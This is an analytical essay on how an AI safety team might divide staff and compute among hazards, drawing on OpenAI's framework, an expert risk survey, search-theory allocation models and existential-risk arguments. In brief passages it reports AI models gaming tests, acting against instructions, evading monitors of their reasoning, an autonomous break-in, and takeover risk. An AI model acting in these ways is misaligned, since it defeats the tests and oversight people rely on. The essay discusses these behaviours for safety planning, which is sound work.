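| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Has its own capability threshold | Evaluate against the threshold |
| Anthropic's policy (October 2024) | Acknowledged, without a threshold | Consult experts |

OpenAI and Anthropic both left manipulation out of their main commitments, but OpenAI said that it didn't fit the criteria and Anthropic said that it was too poorly understood. The governance document includes manipulation because its purpose is to meet legal requirements. These differences don't show that the companies disagree about how persuasive their models are.

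OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring for influence operations. An operation usually involves many accounts coordinating their posts, which investigators can see in usage records but not in a laboratory test of one conversation. The case is weaker for a model that talks one person into something over several weeks. Each conversation may look harmless, and by the time anyone notices a pattern, the person has already acted.

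Besides monitoring, OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a safeguard. The Model Spec is its public set of rules for how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. Under the revised rules, models should help users make their own decisions. However, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect these rules.

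A safety lead who copies another company's list of hazards will also copy the definition of harm behind it. If the lead of the ten-person team adopted version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, nobody would test for persuasion before release, although the EU Code would require that test if the company had signed it.

### Ranking by 272 experts

The Delphi study avoids having to separate central hazards from peripheral ones, because its experts rated all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues took these risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers ran the three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed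 all three. The results came out in June 2026.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, some easy to count, such as deaths and financial losses, and others much harder, such as damage to privacy or democratic norms. Experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", with no new AI-specific precautions, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

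Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

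"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. This category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems.

The severity scores are so close together that their order means very little. They also hide a lot. Suppose one expert puts 10 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 25 on substantial, 35 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The mean severity is

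0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

A second expert puts nothing on negligible, 10 on minor, 40 on substantial, 45 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. That also comes to 3.45, although the second expert thinks catastrophe is a quarter as likely as the first expert does.

Mean severity also differs from expected harm. For physical harm, the "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties and the "severe" level goes up to a million deaths, so one step on the scale can represent a ten-thousandfold difference. To allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, a safety lead would have to go back to the distributions and assign a numerical amount of harm to each level.

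The experts put false information in their top five, but OpenAI includes it in neither its Tracked Categories nor its Research Categories. One explanation is that the experts could count harm to democratic norms, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include. Another is that false information is already widespread, so the experts may have been confident that it would cause at least moderate harm. We can't tell from the published averages which explanation is right.

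This result isn't evidence that OpenAI should have kept persuasion, though, because the study defines false information as errors that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Deliberate manipulation comes under other categories. Persuasion is listed under dangerous capabilities, which ranked first, while disinformation and influence is a separate category that wasn't in the top five by severity. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three main concerns, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, third behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%), and false information wasn't among the five most common choices. The experts do seem to worry about manipulation, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the question about their main concerns.

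Only a little more than a quarter of the panel picked the most popular risk. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have been picked by about 12.5% of the panel.

In the second scenario, with pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. It fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, and by 8 points to 9% for misalignment. Five risks stayed above 10%: the two at 12%, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The chance of catastrophe from false information fell below 10%.

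A large fall may mean that effort on that hazard is effective, but Saeri and colleagues warn that it could also mean that work was already under way or that a higher starting figure had further to fall. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### How far to trust the ranking

The risks are also hard to compare because a different group of experts rated each one. Experts scored severity only in areas where they said they had relevant knowledge, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If specialists in weapons tend to be more pessimistic than specialists in bias, weapons will get a higher severity score even if the two hazards are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI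 risk may be more worried than other experts.

The probabilities may also be too high. The panelists were risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used much stricter definitions, including one that required 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This gives some support to the view that the risks are large, but an error of that size could mean that a 12.8% estimate should be about 1%, and the top five estimates differ by only a few percentage points.

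The severity scale is weak partly because it required the researchers to treat very different harms as equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million. The scale also had no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe for hazards with no past cases to judge from, such as misalignment and power centralisation. The panel was also 79% European or North American.

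The study's most important limit as a guide to dividing safety effort is that the researchers didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They acknowledge that they ranked perceived danger and made no cost-benefit analysis. Some of the top risks aren't really jobs for a safety team. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the danger from power centralisation and inequality to market structure, which they would address through competition policy and labour protections. A developer with ten safety staff could agree with every rating and still have no reason to assign anyone to power centralisation.

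The survey's responses also predate its publication. The last round ended in November 2025, before Astra reached Critical and the Hugging Face break-in occurred, so experts might well rate misalignment differently now.

### Does "measurable" exclude what nobody understands?

The expert ranking has one clear advantage over OpenAI's criteria, because a hazard can rank high on it even if nobody knows how to measure it. Under OpenAI's criteria, a hazard that nobody understands can stay neglected. It has no good evaluation, so it fails the measurable test. It then gets fewer staff, which makes it less likely that anyone will develop an evaluation. Similarly, Chalkidis and Søgaard suggested that gaps in published research arise partly because researchers choose problems for which they already have data.

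There is still a good reason for the test. OpenAI promises to hold back a model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards are good enough, and this promise is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Before every launch, staff would have to argue again about whether the model had crossed the threshold, with executives who want to ship. A company that tracked 20 hazards it couldn't measure would probably write a vague paragraph about each one in every safety report.

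OpenAI uses Research Categories for hazards such as replication and nuclear weapons, which lack a mature threat model or a way to study them properly, and it commits to working on those gaps. Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of each Research Category and can recommend changes to the framework. Some of these categories already affect releases. For example, if a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

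This is a good answer in principle, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. OpenAI sets no minimum staffing for a Research Category and no deadline for promoting one or explaining why it hasn't. Nineteen months after version 2, it doesn't appear to have promoted any. The break-in at Hugging Face closely fits the definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A hazard on the second list therefore caused damage before OpenAI had finished working out how to measure it.

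One possible solution is to use provisional thresholds, as OpenAI does in its governance document. The company acknowledges that most of its published tiers for loss of control are exploratory and may change substantially. At the second tier, for example, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Staff can test models against a rough threshold like this while they work on a better one. But a company might treat a model as safe because it passed a poor test, so it would be sensible to use provisional tests only to identify possible dangers, not to conclude that a model is safe.

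The objection is weaker for persuasion. OpenAI had evaluated persuasion before, and it said it left persuasion out because of how it defines severe harm. Better measurements would put persuasion back on the list only if they showed that it could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critics who want it back should therefore argue about what counts as severe harm.

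### Using both methods

With criteria, staff know what they must do before a launch, and the company has to give a reason when it leaves something out. A ranking doesn't provide instructions, but it covers hazards that are missing from the criteria. So it makes sense to use criteria to decide which hazards can hold up a release, and a ranking to check the criteria for mistakes.

If the team of ten applied OpenAI's five criteria to its own hazards, help with biological weapons would meet all of them. Acting against instructions would probably fail the measurement criterion, and gaming tests would fail because it does no direct damage, so both would go on a research list. Emotional dependence, biased answers and invented facts would be left out, most likely because they would fail the severity criterion.

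The lead would then compare this with the experts' ranking and see that invented facts, or something close to them, came fifth of 24. That doesn't oblige the team to move anyone. The experts may have been thinking of harm across the whole of society, of which one company's model causes a small part. But the lead should be able to say which test kept the hazard out, and what to do next depends on the answer:

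- If a hazard fails only the measurable test, somebody should be working on a measurement, with a date for reviewing the result.
- If it fails the severity test, the lead should check whether the definition leaves out harms that the company cares about, such as damage to elections.
- If it fails the net-new test, the lead should check whether AI has made the old harm much cheaper or more common.
- If it does no direct damage but other safeguards depend on it, as with gaming tests, the lead should treat it as central whatever the five tests say.

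The last of these departs from OpenAI's published criteria, though not from what the company has been doing since August.

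## Dividing staff by the harm their work prevents

The largest hazard shouldn't automatically get all of a safety team's staff. Staffing should depend on the marginal return, which is the expected harm that one more unit of effort on a hazard would prevent. Suppose that help with biological weapons is by far the worst thing a team's model could do. Six people already work on it, and a seventh would mostly rerun their tests. Nobody works on invented facts, and one engineer could remove a third of them by connecting the model to a search tool. That engineer may well prevent more harm by working on invented facts, even though the weapons hazard is larger.

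### The rule of equal marginal returns

The problem needs three numbers for each hazard. L is the expected harm if nobody works on it, e is the number of staff who do, and k is how hard the hazard is to reduce. If each extra person removes the same fraction of whatever harm is left, then

remaining harm = L × exp(−e/k)

With nobody at work, the remaining harm is L. With k people it is about 37% of L, and halving it takes about 0.7 × k people, so a large k means a stubborn hazard. The team wants to choose the values of e that make the total remaining harm as small as possible:

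total = L₁ × exp(−e₁/k₁) + L₂ × exp(−e₂/k₂) + …

where the values of e add up to the size of the team.

The marginal return on a hazard is the rate at which its remaining harm falls as staff join. This rate is (L/k) × exp(−e/k), which starts at L/k and shrinks as the team completes the easier fixes.

Suppose the marginal return is 30 on one hazard and 20 on another. Moving one day a week of somebody's time, a fifth of a person, from the second to the first prevents about 6 units of harm and gives up about 4. The lead should keep moving time until the two returns are equal. At the best division, then, every hazard that has staff has the same marginal return, λ, and a hazard with no staff has a starting return no higher than λ. Setting (L/k) × exp(−e/k) equal to λ and solving for e gives

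e = k × ln(L / (k × λ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The size of the team fixes λ, because only one value makes the staff numbers add up correctly.

The US Navy worked on the same problem in the 1940s. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the solution that the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up in 1946 for dividing a search between areas of sea. In that problem, L is the chance that the submarine is in an area, and k is the size of the area divided by the width that the searcher can sweep. The exponential comes from the assumption that the searcher moves at random and so keeps crossing water already covered. An area gets no search if the chance per square mile is too low, even if the area is so big that the submarine is more likely to be there than in any other area. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) treats this as a general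 question about dividing limited effort between two related tasks.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A team of ten faces three hazards, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Hazard | L, harm with no work | k, difficulty | Starting marginal return (L/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 40 |

If nobody does anything, the total harm is 1,140. The lead could divide the team in several ways (staff numbers are rounded):

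| Division | Staff on A | Staff on B | Staff on C | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 940 |
| Everyone on A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 919 |
| In proportion to L | 8.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 896 |
| Best division | 7.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 890 |
| Best division in whole people | 7 | 2 | 1 | 891 |

Putting everyone on A prevents more harm than an even split, but it still wastes effort. The tenth person on A prevents about 20 units of harm but would prevent 39 as the first person on B. At the best division, a little more time on any of the three hazards would prevent harm at the same rate, about 21 units per person.

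Most of the harm remains however the lead divides the staff, because halving the harm from A would take 28 people. The best division prevents about 250 units of harm, a quarter more than the even split, which prevents about 200.

The right share for A also depends on the size of the team. A team of one should spend all its time on B and C, where the first hours achieve more than they would on A. The team should start work on A, the largest hazard, only once it reaches about two people, and should then give A 93% of any staff time it adds. A large team can therefore be right to put nearly everyone on A.

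When new staff join, the lead can leave existing staff where they are and assign only the newcomers, as long as the estimates haven't changed. Engler describes the underlying property of the search problem, which Koopman noticed and James Dobbie later studied: the best division of a larger total is the old division plus the best division of the addition.

### Effort in proportion to harm, and triage

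In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues attribute to ISO 31000 the rule that effort should be proportional to expected harm. The 2018 edition of the standard, ISO's *Risk management*, doesn't contain that rule. It uses "proportionate" only to describe fitting the risk-management process to an organisation's circumstances. Its guidance on choosing how to respond to a risk is to balance the benefits against the "costs, effort or disadvantages of implementation", which is closer to the marginal-return rule.

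The proportional rule is still popular for good reason, since it needs only L, which is easier to estimate than k. It is also exactly right if k is proportional to L, so that a hazard ten times as large is ten times as hard to reduce, because the starting returns are then the same for every hazard. In the example they are 25, 50 and 40, which is close enough for the rule to do well.

The proportional rule can also do badly. Suppose A is ten times harder to reduce, with a k of 400, and nothing else changes. The best division now gives A only 1.2 people and leaves 1,004 units of harm. The proportional rule still gives A 8.8 people, who together remove about 22 units, and it leaves 1,071.

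A plain ranking is a worse guide than either because it leaves out L. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranks can hide that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If A's expected harm were 110 instead of 1,000, A would still rank first, but its best share would fall from 7.6 people to 1.4.

The US standards agency NIST recommends triage in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources and gives the highest risks the most urgent priority and the most thorough treatment. Hospital triage also considers which patients treatment can help. NIST's passage on priorities mentions the level of risk and the potential impact, but not how far work would reduce them. A lead who follows it literally could assign most of the team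 to a hazard like the harder version of A.

If the risk is unacceptable, for instance because it could be catastrophic, NIST says that development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it. The marginal-return rule has no such limit. The best division of staff in the example still leaves 890 of the original 1,140 units of harm. If that is too much, moving people between hazards won't solve the problem, and the company has to hire more people, or delay or withhold the model.

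### When a small team achieves nothing

The exponential formula assumes that the first hours on a hazard are the most productive. This is often false for safety work. For instance, two people are probably too few to run a credible biological-weapons test. Search theorists raised similar doubts. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. Engler gives mineral prospecting and oil exploration as examples of where it fails.

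Suppose that work on A achieves nothing with fewer than nine people, halves the harm from A with nine, and gains nothing from a tenth. B and C are as before. A team of ten should now put nine people on A and have the tenth work mostly on B, which leaves about 600 units of harm. The division that was best under the smooth formula, with 7.6 people on A, would leave 1,062 units because the people on A would achieve nothing.

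A team of eight can't reach the threshold, so it should assign no one to A. With about 5.5 people on B and 2.5 on C, the remaining harm is about 1,010. A team of nine should put everyone on A, which reduces the remaining harm to 640. The ninth hire cuts the remaining harm by 370, compared with about 21 for an extra hire in the original example. A lead with eight people should try hard to hire or borrow a ninth before giving up on A.

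The lead has to compare whole plans to find this answer, because equalizing marginal returns can't lead to it. With five people on A, a sixth would achieve nothing, so a lead who moves one person at a time will never get to nine.

*Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019), a machine-learning paper on allocating resources, covers the case where each option needs its own minimum effort. Finding the best allocation is then a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which each option gets its full minimum or nothing. Suppose a team of ten has three possible projects. One needs six people and would prevent 60 units of harm, and the other two need five people each and would prevent 40 and 35. If the team starts with the biggest project, it prevents 60 units, and the four people left over can't complete either of the others. The two smaller projects together prevent 75 units, even though the biggest project prevents the most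 harm per person.

A lead can look for thresholds by asking specialists what they would deliver with two people and with five. If two people could produce only a reading list, the hazard probably has a threshold.

### Hazards that affect each other

The formula also treats the hazards as separate, but NIST advises that AI risks "should not be considered in isolation". Suppose hazard C is a model gaming its tests, and the work on A relies on those tests. For simplicity, assume the work on A is effective only in proportion to how much the team has reduced C. If half of C remains, each person working on A achieves half as much as they would if C were eliminated.

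The best division then becomes about 5.9 people on A, 1.9 on B and 2.2 on C, which leaves 920 units. C's share has tripled because other work relies on it, although its direct harm is still the smallest of the three. If the lead ignored the connection and kept the old division, 975 units would remain.

Work that reduces several hazards at once also deserves more staff than its effect on any one of them would justify, because its benefits add up. In the original example, when staff are divided in the best way, an additional specialist prevents harm at a rate of about 21 units on whichever hazard they choose. An engineer whose work helps with all three hazards needs to be only a third as effective on each to match that. A lead who budgets for each hazard separately can easily overlook this engineer, who looks mediocre to each hazard's owner.

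The success of different projects may also be linked. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that funding projects in priority order until the money runs out fails to reduce risk the most when their results are uncertain but correlated. Suppose the top two projects protect against different hazards but use the same monitoring model. If the monitor fails, both projects fail. This doesn't change the average harm, but it matters to a company that especially wants to avoid everything going wrong together. That company might prefer to fund one of the two and a lower-ranked project that works differently. Cox recommends choosing the whole portfolio at once.

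### When the estimates are wrong

The best division is very sensitive to L. A should get about 1.1 people if its true expected harm is 100 rather than 1,000, and all ten if it is 10,000. Errors of this size are realistic for catastrophic hazards, where estimates from expert surveys and forecasting platforms differ by up to a factor of about ten.

A lead who wants to minimise expected harm and can't tell which estimate of L is right should use the average, because remaining harm is proportional to L. If 100 and 10,000 are equally likely, the average is 5,050, and everyone should work on A. Uncertainty about the size of a hazard therefore tends to favour large hazards, since the highest estimate dominates the average, and more staff can end up on A when less is known about it. Many people reasonably find this hard to accept, because the whole plan then depends on the estimate that is hardest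 to check.

Uncertainty about k can instead lower the best share for A. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on regulating the pace of AI development, describes the productivity of safety research as unknown. If A is equally likely to have a k of 20 or to be a hazard that no amount of work helps, the starting return on A still averages 25. But the best share for A falls from 7.6 people to 7.1, because returns fall faster if the work is useful at all.

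If the lead learned in advance which case was true, the team could put about nine people on A in one case and none in the other, and the expected remaining harm would fall from about 904 to 871. Two extra hires would reduce expected harm by about as much, so a short trial project on A to find out which case is true could be a good use of time even if it reduced no harm itself.

### What a staffing floor costs

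A staffing floor, a guaranteed minimum number of staff for a hazard, moves staff towards the smaller hazards. This can reduce the total harm prevented, by an amount that depends on how high the floor is and whether the largest hazard has a threshold.

In the original example, requiring at least one person on every hazard raises the remaining harm by only about one unit, because B would have had more than one person anyway and C would have had nearly one. Requiring at least two raises the total from 890 to 903, and requiring at least three raises it to 929.

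With the threshold of nine, the same policy can greatly increase the harm that remains. If B and C must each keep one person, the eight left for A can't achieve anything there, so the team does best by putting everyone on B and C. That leaves about 1,005 units of harm instead of 600. But if one person can split their time between B and C, the other nine can work on A and only about 602 units remain. A lead who wants floors should therefore check whether they leave enough people for A, and consider defining them in hours.

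These figures include only the harm that work prevents directly. Someone who watches a small hazard may also notice that it is growing, and the formula does not include that benefit.

### Computing power, and when to use it

The same comparison works for computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether computing power for safety should come from paying customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan compares the two sources by how much moving computing power from each to safety reduces hazard per unit of service that customers lose.

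Taking computing power from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay any new model. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also keeps the world at each level of danger for longer. Customers then wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends. Which source is better depends on how much of that power could serve customers. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take computing power from customers if they would get more than 63.5% of the total after capability research ends, and from capability research if they would get less. The answer also changes if capability research starts with a large enough share. Gan cites one lab's 2026 accounts, which put at least 73% of its computing costs outside paying customers, and concludes that on those figures capability research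 is the better source in any case.

The formula for dividing staff does not account for when they start, though two people who start a year before a dangerous capability arrives may prevent more harm than four who start afterwards. Gan finds that safety work funded by customers should generally come early relative to customer use, because knowledge gained early reduces every later hazard.

Gan's results describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The model starts with half of computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% with customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety work early reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. The effectiveness of safety research is also an assumption.

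### How outside pressure changes what gets done

So far the person dividing the staff has wanted to prevent as much harm as possible. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The loss can be measured in terms of the developer's speed, so a safeguard might reduce usefulness by as much as a 20% slowdown would. The developer adopts the measures that gain the most safety for the usefulness they give up, which is the marginal-return rule again with lost usefulness in place of staff. Someone who wants more safety can invent measures that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness in total.

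The model fits what Redwood calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which agrees with the safety advocate about the risks but has, say, a rival a year behind it. It can also fit a developer that cares less about the risks. If valuable employees threaten to quit, the company might offer them concessions up to some limit on the total burden on it. The employees choose the concessions, so they will pick the ones they think reduce risk most.

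The model doesn't apply when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, because the company then does whatever satisfies them with the least effort. If its own staff complain without having thought much about the risks, it will address the complaints. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will too. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, and outsiders must be able to verify them. Redwood thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the ones its model fits.

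A law that capped total risk would avoid the problem by letting the developer comply in whatever way took the fewest resources. Redwood doubts that such a law will pass. It expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than setting a cap.

Suppose a regulator demands that the invented team run a detailed programme on hazard C that takes three people. If they come from the existing ten, the remaining harm rises from 890 to 921, slightly worse than putting everyone on A. If the company hires three more people, the remaining harm falls from 890 to 857. So a lead who faces an outside demand should find out early whether it comes with extra staff.

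Redwood suggests judging a proposal partly by its political feasibility, including how easy it is to explain and verify and how much it costs the company. It also favours measures that still work if the company isn't very sincere about them. AI control is its term for safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. Redwood likes control partly because it thinks outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than alignment, which helps when a company isn't sincere.

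This model measures safety using its user's estimates of harm, which can be wrong. The regulator may have heard from people whom the company's estimates left out. If the true expected harm from C is 400 rather than 40, the best division of the original ten people gives C 2.9, so the regulator's demand for three was almost right.

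## The case for concentrating on the decisive problem

The marginal-return rule assigns nearly everyone to one hazard only if the estimates favour it. Some AI safety researchers think teams should concentrate on the decisive problem even though the estimates are unreliable. They argue that some errors can't be corrected, and that other safety work is wasted if the decisive problem stays unsolved. They also expect commerce and law to deal with many of the other hazards, and they worry that teams drift towards easier work unless someone stops them.

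### Errors that nobody can correct

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument from irreversibility in 2002, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) restates it for AI researchers. An existential risk is one that could permanently destroy humanity's potential, for example through extinction. People can learn from an ordinary accident, but they get no second attempt after an existential one. A society that accepts some rate of car crashes therefore can't accept any rate of existential catastrophes, and it should keep reducing the risk of them long after it would have stopped working on an ordinary risk.

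Hendrycks and Mazeika measure progress in "nines" of reliability. A system with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe has two nines, and one with a 99.9% chance has three. Each extra nine makes catastrophe ten times less likely and, if the risk is the same every year, makes the expected wait for one ten times longer. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that returns to improving reliability don't diminish steeply.

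Whether returns diminish as a risk falls depends on what one counts. Cutting an annual risk from 10% to 1% removes nine percentage points and adds 90 years to the expected time before the event occurs. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% removes only 0.9 points but adds 900 years. Returns therefore fall quickly for someone who cares mainly about the next decade, and rise for someone who gives equal weight to later generations and expects the lower risk to last. Neither calculation accounts for the effort required, and the second cut may take far more than the first.

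Grey and Segerie make the argument more cautiously in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They say that some researchers prioritize preventing unlikely disasters, alongside work on current harms, because such disasters could be irreversible. They also say that people disagree about the right balance.

A good reason to put extra effort into an irreversible hazard is that the team can't rely on trial and error. If a released model invents facts, the team can read the complaints and fix it, but work on an irreversible hazard has to be done in advance. Permanence alone doesn't justify giving a hazard more than its share of staff, because a lead who has counted everything extinction would destroy has already included the full loss in the expected harm.

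The main objection is that tiny, poorly known probabilities could then justify anything. Hendrycks and Mazeika invite this objection by calling existential risk "limitlessly great". They reach that conclusion by dividing by humanity's ability to cope, which is zero if the loss is permanent. If the risk were infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would outweigh every ordinary hazard, and a lead could not choose between two such chances. But Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their equation as only notional, so dividing by zero in it doesn't prove that the risk is infinite.

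Using finite numbers makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected harm of eight deaths. Also counting a quadrillion people who might otherwise live later raises the expected harm to about a million deaths.

For AI, though, the published probabilities aren't that small. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite estimates of a few percent over the next century. Even a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths would have an expected harm of 80,000 deaths, without counting future people. The objection is stronger against particular projects, because one team's work may change the probability by an amount too small to measure. A lead can ask anyone proposing such a project to explain how the harm would happen, how the work would prevent it, and what result would show that the work was failing. If the only answer is that the stakes are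 enormous, the lead should turn the project down.

The argument also doesn't always favour the hazards people expect. Hendrycks and Mazeika include "enfeeblement", in which people hand so many tasks to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves, among possible routes to existential catastrophe. A team that gave extra weight to irreversible harm might therefore need to assign someone to work on deskilling, which most developers treat as peripheral if they consider it at all.

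### Gains that depend on the decisive problem

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on aligning very capable AI, made the argument from dependence in a 2022 essay about plans for alignment. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI system's abilities will start to extend far beyond what it learned in training.
2. Its alignment won't extend equally well, so methods that kept it safe before will stop working.
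3. A system that is both this capable and misaligned would probably kill everyone.
4. Alignment work that doesn't address this change will therefore not be enough, however well it works on today's models.

Soares calls the change a "sharp left turn" and examines whether other researchers' plans deal with it. One plan is to train models to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He replies that nobody knows how to keep a system directed at any chosen goal through the change, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than most goals. Another plan is to train a second system to report what the main model knows. He expects the second system to stop understanding the main model just when that model's abilities start to grow rapidly.

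In an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the challenges he considered most central. He compared the field to pandemic planners who ignore the worst outbreaks and spend most of their effort on getting people to eat better.

Soares says that solving the decisive problem is necessary but not sufficient, and he supports work on other real problems. He also doesn't want everyone to work on one project. He would start to think the odds were good if 200 people were pursuing 100 largely unrelated approaches, even if he doubted each one.

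His essay is about alignment research. To apply it to everything a safety team does, one also has to assume that failure on the decisive problem would wipe out the gains on other hazards, which is only partly true. If a model doesn't give someone dangerous medical advice this year, that person has benefited whatever happens later, so failure would wipe out only the future gains.

Suppose that work on invented facts would prevent 10 units of harm a year for 20 years, or 200 in total, and that failure on the decisive problem would end everything after year five. If there is a 20% chance of failure, the expected benefit is

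50 + 0.8 × 150 = 170

If there is a 90% chance, it is

50 + 0.1 × 150 = 65

So dependence is a strong reason to drop other work only if one is very pessimistic, as Soares is, or expects the failure very soon. Otherwise, it mainly makes work on the decisive problem more valuable, because a solution protects the later benefits of the other work.

Concentrating on the decisive problem is difficult because researchers disagree about which part of alignment is hard. Soares thinks the hard part is directing a very capable system at any goal at all. Some researchers replied that they considered a sharp left turn unlikely and were working on the situations they expected. One researcher he criticised gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right. Soares's essay isn't a reliable guide to what his opponents think, because he wrote most of their side as imaginary dialogue and warned that he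 had probably misunderstood some of them.

Waiting for evidence may not settle the dispute. Soares doesn't expect the field to get much more warning than it already has. If he is right, a lead who waits for proof will act too late. But he may be wrong, and a team that follows him could then spend years on the wrong problem without finding out.

This disagreement matters more for choosing between alignment projects than for choosing between alignment and other hazards. Nobody in the dispute thinks biased answers are the hard part, so a lead could have good reason to move people from bias to alignment and still not know which alignment project to give them. Ten people can't cover every candidate, so the lead should find out which ones other organisations are already working on. The team can also identify some dependencies without a theory of what is hard. Test-gaming is one, and they can start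 work on it now.

### Harms that others will pay to reduce

Companies have commercial reasons to spend money on safety, because harmful products damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. A company should keep spending for these reasons until another dollar on safety earns it no more than another dollar on making its models more capable. A specialist who takes a job doing this kind of work adds little, because the company would probably have hired somebody else. The same specialist would add more by working on a hazard that no company or regulator has much reason to reduce. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the related point that problems are more likely to be neglected when they don't fit companies' short-term incentives.

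Economic research partly supports concentrating on the decisive problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that market forces add to the pressure of legal liability where risks are small or a product causes the accident, but create too little pressure to prevent other catastrophic accidents, such as those that hurt people who never bought the product.

Liability also has a ceiling, because a company can't pay more than it owns. One with $50 billion in assets can lose only $50 billion, whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Trout suggests compulsory insurance as a remedy, which suits Trout's employer, an AI insurance company, but the point about assets doesn't depend on that.

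The argument has more trouble with harms that companies profit from. Grey and Segerie warn that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. Emotional dependence is a likely example. For the team of ten, the incentives might look like this, although other people would fill in some of the cells differently:

| Hazard | Who has a reason to pay for reducing it? | Would the work happen without safety staff? |
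|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Customers who need accurate answers | Mostly |
| Biased answers | Some customers, and companies subject to discrimination law | Partly |
| Emotional dependence | Few customers, and heavy use may raise revenue | Probably not |
| Help with biological weapons | Governments, and the company up to the value of its assets | Partly |
| Acting against instructions | Customers, as long as they can see the failures | Partly |
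| Recognising and gaming tests | The company, unless it prefers a good score to a true one | Uncertain |

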